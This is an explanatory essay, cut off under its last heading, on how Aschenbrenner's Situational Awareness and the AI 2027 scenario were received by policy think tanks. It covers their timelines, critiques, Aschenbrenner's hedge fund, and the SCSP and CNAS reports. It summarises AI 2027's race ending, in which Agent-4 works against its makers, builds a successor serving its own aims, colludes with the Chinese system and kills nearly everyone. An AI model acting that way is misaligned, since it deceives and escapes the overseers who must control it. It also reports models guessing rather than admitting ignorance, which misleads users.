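# How policy think tanks received Situational Awareness and AI 2027

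## What the two texts say and what they ask of governments

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all cognitive work at the level of a capable human. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all such work. In 2024 and 2025, two long texts brought to a wide readership the view that AGI could arrive by about 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues the case in an essay. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published ten months later, tells it as a story with dates. People in the field use "short timelines" for the belief that AGI is likely only a few years away. Both texts deal at length with the US government and with China, and the organizations that advise American officials on security and technology soon had to assess them.

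### The authors

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated at nineteen, first in his class. He later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than their makers. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says the reason was that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI considered a leak of sensitive information.

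Leopold Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024. The essay runs to 165 pages and about 50,000 words, by the count in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He wrote with an insider's training, but he had also already founded an AGI-focused investment firm that stood to gain if his forecast proved right. He says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

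*AI 2027* appeared on April 3, 2025, from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo had written a scenario that foresaw chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million. Three co-authors worked on the content of *AI 2027* with him. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, one of the oldest American defence think tanks. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean, a student at Harvard, had held a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, rewrote the draft in livelier prose. Several of these people had ties to policy organisations before they published anything together, which makes it harder to tell whether an idea spread through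 the text or through their personal contacts.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Each step in the argument of *Situational Awareness* matters only if the previous one holds. The first step is what Aschenbrenner calls counting the OOMs, or "orders of magnitude", each of which is a tenfold increase. He counts growth in the physical computing power used to train the largest models and in algorithmic efficiency, and he puts each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. If a better method reaches the same result with a tenth of the computation, he counts that as a tenfold gain in efficiency. The product of the two quantities is "effective compute".

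Aschenbrenner leaves a third source of progress out of the count. He calls it "unhobbling", meaning the removal of obvious handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. A chatbot is hobbled, for example, if it must answer at once, without tools or long-term memory. Once those limits are removed, he expects the chatbot to become an agent, something close to a remote colleague who can take on a project and finish it.

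Aschenbrenner turns these quantities into a date by extrapolating from past models. He suggests that GPT-2, from 2019, was about as capable as a preschooler, and that GPT-4, from 2023, was about as capable as a smart high-school student. Another jump of the same size in the next four years would lead to systems that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He calls this "strikingly plausible" by 2027 and adds that it requires only believing in straight lines on a graph.

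Aschenbrenner supports his straight-line extrapolations with past cases in which sceptics were wrong. In 2021 GPT-3 solved about 5% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition questions, and professional forecasters expected little improvement within a year. By mid-2022 the best model had reached 50%, and by the time of the essay scores were above 90%. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best model at that time scored about 60%, compared with roughly 80% for people with doctorates in the relevant subject, and he expected the gap to close within a model generation or two. These cases are good evidence that experts had been underestimating progress on tests, but weaker evidence about jobs, because a model that scores well on an exam may not be able to carry out months of research. Situational Awareness relies mostly on the school-age comparison to get from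 test scores to jobs, and Aschenbrenner admits that the comparison is flawed.

### The arithmetic for four years

Half an order of magnitude is a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. If computing power grows by that factor each year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2027, it grows by 4 × 0.5 = 2 orders of magnitude, or 100-fold. Algorithmic efficiency also grows 100-fold, so effective compute grows 100 × 100 = 10,000-fold.

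Aschenbrenner, however, tells the reader to expect a scale-up of about 100,000 times, or five orders of magnitude, over the same four years. That requires a combined rate of 1.25 orders of magnitude a year, but the two rounded rates in the summary add up to 1. At that rate, the increase would take five years and arrive at the end of 2028. The discrepancy is smaller than it looks, because the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* allows for anything from three to six orders of magnitude by 2027, which includes both the four implied by the stated rates and the headline five. That range is very wide, running from 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. The essay also concedes that a shortage of training data could slow everything down unless researchers find new methods.

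### From automated research to a government project

Aschenbrenner expects progress to speed up sharply once AI can do AI research, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Companies could run hundreds of millions of copies of such a system. He thinks these copies might compress a decade of algorithmic progress, five orders of magnitude or more, into a year or less. The decade figure is consistent with the earlier rate of half an order of magnitude a year. Progress would be at least ten times faster, taking AI from human level to superintelligence before the end of the 2020s.

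Aschenbrenner then turns to military power, arguing that a superintelligent system could design new weapons, break into an enemy's computers and run a much faster-growing economy. He believes a lead of months might decide a war and that the whole existing US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. A state has a decisive advantage when its lead in AI is so large that rivals can no longer resist it. He adds that China is still well placed to compete for that advantage.

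Vulnerability to espionage then becomes the greatest weakness in the American position. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner judges that the leading laboratories protect neither their weights nor their research secrets against a determined state, and so are in effect handing AGI to the Chinese Communist Party. If he is right, an American lead in research matters little, because China can steal the finished model.

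All this leads up to *IV. The Project*, where Aschenbrenner turns to government. He expects Washington to grow more worried in 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration of what AI can do or the discovery of Chinese infiltration. Officials will then ask whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project, a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. He expects some form of it to be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. In his account, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site, the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and electric power. He thinks outright nationalization is possible but not necessary. The companies might work with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does now.

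Aschenbrenner describes himself as a believer in the private sector, but he wants superintelligence to be developed through a government project. Security alone would be reason enough for him, since he doubts that any private company can withstand the full effort of a hostile intelligence service. He also objects to leaving such a powerful weapon in the hands of a chief executive or a nonprofit board, when courts, constitutions and military traditions have at least been used for centuries to restrain governments. He thinks startups under commercial pressure may rush through the most dangerous period, and that only a state could build a coalition of democracies and later enforce a nonproliferation regime against countries such as North Korea. He considers regulation too slow for a year in which the facts change weekly.

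Aschenbrenner insists twice in the chapter that his main claim is descriptive: the government will take over whether anyone likes it or not. Yet he also calls the project the only sane option available, and argues for it over many pages. An official may think a government takeover likely and still consider it a mistake. Aschenbrenner leaves some room for that doubt, since he is not confident that a government project would be competent, only that the alternative is worse.

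### AI 2027

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, takes the form of a story instead. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, and after reaching an ending they discarded the result and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out events as companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. They compare their effort to the US military's war games over Taiwan, which are useful for finding questions nobody had asked, even though nobody expects a real war to follow the game. On the project's website, they also credit FutureSearch, a forecasting company, with independent estimates.

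AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's first important model, Agent-1, takes 4 × 10^27 computing operations to train, 200 times the figure AI 2027 gives for GPT-4.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Speed of algorithmic progress at OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Personal-assistant agents stumble, while coding and research agents start to change their professions | Normal |
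| Early 2026 | Agent-1 takes over much of the routine coding inside OpenBrain | 1.5 times normal |
| Mid-2026 | China gathers its AI research into one national effort | |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 works alongside the human researchers and never stops learning | 3 times |
| February 2027 | Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 | |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than the best human programmers | 4 times |
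| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses human AI researchers | About 50 times |
| October 2027 | A leak reveals that Agent-4 may be working against its makers | |

The argument rests mostly on the third column. Each model helps to build the next, so the intervals between models shrink, and by the autumn of 2027 OpenBrain makes roughly a year of ordinary progress every week. Superhuman coding alone speeds up progress only fourfold, because experiments still need computing time and people still have to decide which ones to run. Progress speeds up much more when AI takes over those decisions as well.

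The theft in February brings China close enough behind that every later proposal to pause meets the objection that China will not pause. The story splits in October, when a committee of company leaders and government officials has to choose whether to keep using Agent-4 or to stop and investigate it.

In the race ending, the committee carries on with Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves its own aims. The American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can read. Humans keep control, but only a few of them hold it. In his summary of the project, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander expects that success would by default leave power with a few dozen technology magnates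 and members of the US executive branch, an outcome he calls "technofeudalism". The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed to follow from the earlier events, then added the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful conclusion from about the same starting point.

### Most likely year and median year

The title of AI 2027 led many readers to suppose that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AGI in 2027. In a note added on November 22, 2025, to prevent misunderstandings, they explain that 2027 was their modal (most likely) year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later.

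The mode of a forecast is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two coincide when a forecast is symmetrical, but forecasts of new technology rarely are. An invention cannot arrive before today, while it can always be delayed by decades, so the probabilities have a long tail on the late side. Suppose that a forecaster at the start of 2026 gives these chances for the arrival of AGI (the numbers are invented for illustration):

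| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 8% | 65% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 15% (3% a year) | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, the only year with a chance as high as 20%. The median is 2029, the year in which the running total passes 50%. This forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still bet four to one against it. If 2027 ends without AGI, the forecast has not failed, since it gave 70% to later dates or to never. But the median will move from 2029 to the end of 2030, because the first two rows drop out and half of the remaining 70% falls between 2028 and 2030. The forecaster will have learned nothing except that two years have passed without AGI. Critics may still take the later date for a retreat, and officials who remember only the title may think the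 prediction failed.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, Lifland recalls that the scenario's timeline began as Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Kokotajlo's median moved later before publication, while the others regarded 2027 as at least close to the most likely year. According to Astral Codex Ten, his median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028, but the team kept the original date because 2027 was still the year he thought most likely and "would be annoying to change". In the discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on the forum LessWrong, one commenter also gives a median for AGI in the second half of 2028, but calls the scenario's progression of capabilities close to the course he or she thinks most likely. The team has since revised its forecasts.

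These dates are also easy to confuse because they refer to different events: some to AGI, others to the intelligence explosion or the first superhuman coder. When a story places such milestones only months apart, the year given for one is little help in understanding a disagreement over another. Kannegieter (2024), in a review on the national-security law site Lawfare, interprets AGI in Aschenbrenner's essay as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above human level, which is much more than a program that writes code well.

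### What each text asks of governments

The two texts present mostly the same picture of the world. In both, AI automates AI research at about the same time, China steals or is able to steal American models, nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence reliably, and the US government ends up deeply involved. They differ on how the race affects safety.

Aschenbrenner argues that America can "spend some of our lead" on solving the control problem only if it is well ahead of China and its secrets are safe. He therefore wants the government to lock down the laboratories, concentrate the country's talent and chips, and win by a margin. In *AI 2027*, the committee keeps a suspect system running because of the same rivalry. The race leads to extinction in one ending, and humanity survives in the other because the Americans give up part of their lead in time.

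Aschenbrenner imagined almost the same meeting. In his version, safety tests are ambiguous, intelligence reports show that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead, and someone must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He argues that such a decision needs a proper chain of command. But AI 2027 puts officials on the committee, and in the race ending it still decides wrongly. If this story is plausible, government control determines who makes the decision, but those people may still make it out of fear of China.

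*Situational Awareness* sets out a policy programme, although its author calls it a description. *AI 2027* says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. A policy paper that cites the scenario in support of export controls, a treaty or a faster build-up is therefore adding its own recommendation. The two texts agree closely on dates, so accepting short timelines does not by itself commit anyone to either policy.

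### Three grades of reception

A think tank is a research organization that writes about public policy. Its staff turn findings scattered over technical papers, company announcements and legal texts into steps an official could take, preferably naming the agency responsible and the money needed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington institute that specializes in defence, is typical. Its November 2025 report *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, advises the government to give its AI testing centre $59.2 million a year, and an appendix itemizes the figure down to ten cyber experts and ten biologists. People also move between such institutes and government; Janet Egan, the first author, came from the Australian prime minister's department. CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy, so any agreement with Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo in its reports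 is the view of the named writers, not of CNAS.

The texts can influence such organizations to different degrees, and each degree requires a different kind of evidence. A citation is the easiest to establish, because the policy document names one of the two texts. Citations can be critical, as in Kannegieter's review, which cites the essay to dispute its assumptions. An organization goes further and adopts a text when it uses the text's date, scenario or policy demand as a premise of its own work, for example by planning for AGI in 2027 because that is the scenario's date. A document that makes the same claim without naming the text is a parallel argument. The text may have influenced it, but the document does not show this.

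*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy paper on how to secure a national AI programme, cites Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto". It agrees with him that a more secure programme is needed and that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated the leading laboratories. But the passage that cites him also says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before his essay brought the idea into the mainstream. The paper may therefore owe him the idea, or only the audience for it.

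The same difficulty affects every parallel argument, because neither text invented most of its material. Axios described Situational Awareness when it appeared as a synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations, and Aschenbrenner's acknowledgements to researchers at several companies and institutes suggest the same. AI 2027 opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A think tank that writes in 2025 of AGI before 2030 could have taken the date from any of them. Publication dates can rule out influence if the think tank's document came first, but they cannot prove it. A named reference, an acknowledgement or testimony from someone who was present can prove influence.

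The phrase "situational awareness" is a particularly poor guide to whether a text draws on Aschenbrenner's paper, because it has other common uses. It is an old military expression, also common in business, for understanding one's surroundings well enough to plan and act. AI researchers use it as a technical term for a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it. Aschenbrenner applied it to a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, who in his view had grasped what was coming.

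The CNAS report shows that a matching phrase can mislead. One of its main chapters is headed "Situational awareness," and the report appeared seventeen months after the essay made the phrase famous in AI circles. But Egan and colleagues adapt the military meaning, defining it as the government's ability to detect, analyze and understand new AI capabilities and their risks. Neither the body of the report nor any of its 240 notes names the essay, Aschenbrenner or *AI 2027*. The closest it comes is a note on technology companies that dismissed employees after they raised concerns. The note cites a news story of June 4, 2024, the day of the essay's release, about an OpenAI employee who said the company had fired him for taking security worries to its board. The employee is probably Aschenbrenner, but the note supports a recommendation on protecting whistleblowers and is unrelated to his forecast.

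Some of the reasoning is similar, though the report cites neither text. Egan and her co-authors also think that commercial competition will wear down safeguards and that Washington knows too little about a technology vital to national security. But they propose different remedies. They want private companies to keep leading American AI development, with the government testing models, rehearsing for accidents and opening a semi-official dialogue with China on how to respond to them.

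## June to October 2024: the first responses to Situational Awareness

On August 2, 2024, two months after Situational Awareness appeared, Lawfare published Trent Kannegieter's long rebuttal of its prediction of AGI by 2027. Kannegieter worked at Blue River Technology, had earlier been chief of staff at a machine-learning company that John Deere bought, and was about to enter Yale Law School. He argued that the prediction depends on four "leaps of faith": that GPT-4 is about as smart as a good high-school student, that language models can reason, that training data will not run short, and that researchers will stop models from hallucinating, or producing false statements that look true. He thought all four problems were solvable in principle but expected the solutions to require new tools and more than three years.

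### The four leaps of faith and what became of them

Kannegieter objected that the high-school comparison puts people and models on one scale. In 2024 a model could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can, but it might also invent court cases for a legal brief or suggest thickening pizza sauce with glue. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on that scale because it extrapolates from preschooler to high-school student to AI researcher. If no such scale exists, more computing power may still make models better, but nobody can predict from that improvement which job they will be able to do next.

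Models' abilities have remained uneven. Kelly and colleagues at Google (November 2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* out of 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Models of the same generation also prove theorems that mathematicians had tried for years to prove without success. No single school age describes both abilities, so the criticism of Aschenbrenner's method stands, although it did not imply that progress would be slow.

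Kannegieter's boldest claim was that large language models cannot reason, by which he meant that they cannot handle situations absent from their training data. He listed experiments in which models failed to do so. Models that had learned "A is B" could not infer "B is A", and GPT-4 never exceeded 10% accuracy in arithmetic with numbers of five or more digits. He gave most weight to ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples on coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. In July 2024 the best model scored 43%, compared with an average of 84% for people. Aschenbrenner had written that the field was running out of tests hard enough for new models, and Kannegieter offered ARC as a counterexample.

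It lasted less than five months. In December 2024 François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% on a held-out set within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing time. A sceptic could object that OpenAI had trained the model on sample puzzles, but that objection doesn't apply to open problems in mathematics, whose proofs can't be in any training set because they don't exist yet. In November 2026 a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

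So by Kannegieter's own definition, later events have made his objection out of date. His article also shifts at one point from reasoning to "consciousness", as though knowledge work required both. An employer or a general needs the problem solved, whether or not anything in the machine understands the solution.

Kannegieter was partly right about the cause of o3's gains. He wrote that scale alone would not produce AGI without further innovation, and o3 was an innovation as well as a larger investment, because OpenAI had trained it to work through long chains of intermediate steps before it answered. But Aschenbrenner had predicted just this kind of gain, which he called "unhobbling". Kannegieter had dismissed the idea, arguing that a model must already have common sense to break a problem into the right steps. Training gave o3 enough of that ability to make the steps useful.

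ARC was a weak basis for either side's argument. In a discussion summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants thought that benchmark-based definitions of AI were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate a large part of research and development, work alone for long periods or change a military outcome. On the first of these, OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

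That is hard to reconcile with the surveys Kannegieter relied on. The researchers surveyed saw an even chance of automating work such as AI research by 2060, but did not see an even chance of automating all labour until the 2100s. He warned that the surveys might lean towards early dates because of who chose to answer, but for AI research they seem to have leaned towards late ones. Still, a system that fails at half of a set of half-day tasks is not yet the researcher Aschenbrenner predicted for 2027, though his forecast has a year left.

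#### Data

The third leap concerned training data. Kannegieter cited analysts whose median estimate was that high-quality public text would run out in 2028. He added that laboratories might lose data they already had to copyright suits, and that AI-written text was filling the internet with errors that later models would learn from. He also argued that much expertise is not written down, since a master chef, for example, may be unable to explain what he does. Aschenbrenner's main answer was that insiders were optimistic and that computer-generated data might help. Kannegieter asked how anyone would know which data to generate without the real world to compare them with.

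The laboratories partly addressed their need for new human writing by training models on problems whose solutions a computer can check, which requires much less of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely by having it attempt mathematics and programming problems and rewarding correct results. The courts have not cut off the supply of text. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June 2025, a federal judge in California held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, although Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated copies.

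But Kannegieter had also noticed a caveat in one of Aschenbrenner's sources, a talk on AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. The caveat was that most tasks have no reward as clear as winning or losing a game. Later work supports this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The shortage of data did not stop progress in mathematics and code, but the point about unrecorded expertise still applies to much of the work in governments and companies.

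#### Hallucination

Kannegieter found the word "hallucination" only once in Aschenbrenner's 165 pages. He argued that an AI researcher that even occasionally makes things up and then builds on them will soon be useless. Small error rates do compound over a long project. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This calculation assumes that nothing catches mistakes along the way, but proof checkers and software tests catch some, which helps explain why AI can work through long proofs and still give unreliable answers about ordinary facts.

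Hallucination remains a serious problem. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it failed to answer correctly, instead of admitting that it did not know. The share of all its answers that are false is lower. A month earlier, on the same measure, the firm had found 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for one version of Google's Gemini 4. Kannegieter quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling hallucination an inherent feature of language models. The range from 4% to 59% suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce it, and that some of the leading ones have not done so.

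### The policy argument under short timelines

Kannegieter worried more about governments. If leaders believe the contest for superintelligence is existential and will end within a few years, he wrote, they "could potentially rationalize almost anything" to win it. As precedents, he cited the red scares of the Cold War, the Vietnam War and American support for coups in Latin America. He feared that the US government might nationalize AI labs, restrict foreign researchers or ban certain large models. He argued that another decade would give researchers time to improve safety methods and governments time to build trust, so nobody would need to act in desperation.

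Kannegieter's claim that governments can use a looming deadline to justify extreme measures holds whether or not language models can reason. He also claims that this deadline is false, but AI progress since 2024 has weakened that argument. He concedes, too, that extreme moves "might be necessary" if a threat is imminent. Someone convinced of short timelines can therefore accept everything he says about Vietnam and still want a crash programme.

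What survives is an argument about how sure a government should be before it acts. Suppose a measure does good of size B if AGI is imminent and harm of size C if it is not, and let p be the probability that it is imminent. The measure is worth taking when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, that is, when p > C / (B + C).

Suppose needless nationalization would do three times as much harm as timely nationalization would do good. The government should then be more than 75% sure that nationalization is needed before acting. If stronger protection for model weights would do only a ninth as much harm when needless as good when needed, a probability just above 10% that it is needed is enough. These ratios are invented for illustration. Better models raise the probability that such measures are needed, but they do not make needless nationalization less harmful. An official can therefore become far more confident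 in short timelines than Kannegieter was and still reject Aschenbrenner's government project.

One of Kannegieter's reasons even becomes stronger as the deadline approaches. He thought that shutting out foreign researchers and closing off collaboration would slow the work needed to solve AI's hard problems, and each month of delay does more harm when less time is left.

### The investment fund

Kannegieter also pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. The fund, Situational Awareness LP, started at the same time as the essay. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into...*, reports that its first backers included the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe. In a podcast interview tied to the launch, Aschenbrenner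 said that investors could perhaps make a hundred times their money if markets priced in AGI overnight.

The fund did extremely well for two years. Goldman reports that it gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, with more than $1.5 billion in assets. By June 2026 it managed over $20 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports a 439% return for the first half of that year.

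Aschenbrenner's fund grew largely by borrowing, which later nearly ruined it. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own capital. At three to one, a 25% fall in the price of its shares would wipe out that capital. In July 2026 investors lost patience with AI spending that had not yet brought clear returns, and some memory-chip stocks fell by 30%. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to raise it, and the sales pushed prices down further. Citadel, a larger hedge fund, bought most of the public portfolio at more than 10% below market value. Aschenbrenner's fund, which had reached $45 billion, survived with about $10 billion.

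The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). An investment of $100 in January had grown to $539 by the end of June, then fell to $189 by the end of September. AI stocks fell again in October, after the period these figures cover. In November, Aschenbrenner was exploring plans to rebuild the fund and borrow again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026). He told investors that the annualized revenue of AI laboratories would pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027, according to the Chinese-language financial news service 信報財經新聞.

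The fund's gains and its crash are both weak evidence about AGI. *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* (Buchwald, 2026) quotes the fund's founding premise that AI will drive global market returns more than anything else over the next decade. If that premise holds, chipmakers and power companies can prosper whether AGI arrives in 2027 or in 2040. And a fund with that much debt can fail even in a month when AI research is going well.

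Aschenbrenner's conflict of interest still matters. Share prices rise when investors expect more from AI, long before anyone finds out whether they were right, so he stood to gain as soon as other people believed him. That is a good reason to discount the claims in the essay that rest on his word, such as his report that insiders were optimistic about the data shortage, but not the claims that anyone can check, such as the growth of computing power.

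The fund doesn't show that he was insincere either. Sholto Douglas, a friend of his who works at Anthropic, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was backing his views with his own money, and a spokesperson said that almost all of his net worth was in the fund. This is decent evidence that he believes his forecast, but not that the forecast is correct. Some former colleagues were more critical. One said that many people who agree with Aschenbrenner's arguments still disapprove of raising money on AGI hype, "even if the hype is justified". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, makes a similar complaint about the industry, whose pitch to investors centers on the promise of transformative AGI.

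### What Washington had already heard

Some of the Silicon Valley thinking that Aschenbrenner brought together was already common in Washington. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, published its own grand strategy in May 2024, a month before Situational Awareness came out. Its founders came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government from 2018 to 2021.

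SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024) takes its form from NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper that set out American strategy for the Cold War. The writers even styled it as a document that Henry Kissinger had declassified 25 years after its drafting. In a section called "The Road to AGI", they expect AI agents with memory, tools and the ability to carry out plans, and possibly models with general abilities in virtually all tasks. They say history will favour the nations that prepare for AGI, and they cite the Manhattan Project as one occasion when the United States pooled its resources to good effect.

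| | SCSP, May 2024 | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | No date for AGI, but 2025 to 2030 is critical for the wider competition | AGI by about 2027, superintelligence before 2030 |
| Main rivals | China, with Russia, Iran and North Korea | China |
| Who should build AGI | Companies, universities and government, each in its own role | A government project that brings the leading laboratories together at a secure site |
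| The Manhattan Project | One precedent among several, beside the Space Race, the internet and COVID-19 vaccines | The model for what he expects and wants |
| Access to models | A balance of open and proprietary models | Strict secrecy for weights and research methods |
| Risks of AGI | Should not dominate the discussion | A reason for state control and for a safe lead |

SCSP's paper makes a parallel argument, but it came out before Situational Awareness, so the published essay cannot have influenced it. Officials who read both would have found the rivalry with China and the call for national mobilization familiar. Aschenbrenner added a near date and argued from it to one secret project. He also put much more stress on the theft of model weights.

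SCSP's interest in AGI became more urgent that autumn. In September, Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024), in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, described three trends they thought were leading to AGI, and said that many on the team had followed the subject since their days at the national commission. On September 30 Ylli Bajraktari, SCSP's president and a former chief of staff to the national security adviser, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Presidency Is Coming* in Foreign Policy. As its title implies, he thought the winner of that November's election would have to deal with AGI, in a term running to January 2029. That period overlaps with Aschenbrenner's timetable but does not commit Bajraktari to 2027. By January 2025 SCSP was proposing national programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*.

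Over eight months, SCSP went from listing the Manhattan Project as one of several precedents to treating it as a template. Aschenbrenner's essay appeared near the start of that period. The timing is compatible with the essay having influenced SCSP, but equally so with the group having followed AGI for years and seen a new administration coming. A footnote in the January memo, SCSP (2025), cites a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Bajraktari's own article, so the group had other sources for its sense of urgency.

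Some people who wanted nothing like Aschenbrenner's project also expected AGI soon. In October 2024 the columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that AGI was likely to emerge within four years, and he wanted the next president to assemble a global coalition to govern it. His piece ran abroad as Oman Observer's *A Harris presidency Is the only way to stay ahead of AI* (2024).

### The race as a self-fulfilling prophecy

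Aschenbrenner had started out among AI safety researchers, many of whom objected less to his predicted dates than to the effect he might have. A former strategist in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has funded much of the field, told Goldman that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". If American officials think China is racing and start a crash programme, Chinese officials see it and start their own.

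Critics on AI safety forums developed the point in the summer of 2024 with an idea from international relations. Leaders "securitize" an issue when they declare it a threat to survival and persuade the public to accept measures it would otherwise refuse. Aschenbrenner mostly presented China as the threat to the United States and its allies, though he could have presented uncontrolled AI as the threat to humanity. The critics argued that focusing on China undermines his own plan, in which America builds a lead and later uses part of it for safety, because officials who believe survival depends on supremacy will be reluctant to slow down, however far ahead they are. Officials may also misjudge the lead, they added, as Americans did in the late 1950s when they feared a Soviet missile advantage that did not exist. The critics also noted that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in development with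 almost no argument.

Aschenbrenner's defenders answered that his statements about China are factual claims, that anyone who thinks them false should show why, and that unwelcome effects do not make a true warning false. This is a fair defense of only part of the essay, such as the claim that China can steal a model's weights, which does not depend on what Americans write. But whether the two governments race is partly their own choice, and Aschenbrenner calls a race inevitable while trying to persuade one of those governments.

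The timing counts against the strongest charge, that Aschenbrenner created the race. A month before he published Situational Awareness, SCSP was already warning that America's rivals meant to reach the "commanding heights" of technology first, a phrase it took from a 2017 Chinese government plan. At most he intensified an existing rivalry and tied it to a date. The rivalry has not ruled out diplomacy either. CNAS (2026) reports that in May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong a word for the race, whether Aschenbrenner or his critics use it.

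Aaronson, who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI and admired the essay, had a narrower concern. When he first read it, he thought that "some general or national security person" would take it as a call to action. By October 2025 he was worried about who in Washington would act on it, because people who wanted to speed up AI at any cost had gained influence there. He told Goldman that these people would use the essay even if Aschenbrenner did not share their view. They could adopt its case for racing China and ignore its proposal that America spend some of its lead on safety.

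## November 2024 to 2025: the proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

On November 19, 2024, less than six months after Aschenbrenner released his essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, something close to what he had predicted. Most people who argued for or against such a project over the following months were responding to the commission, and only some mentioned Aschenbrenner.

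### What the commission asked for

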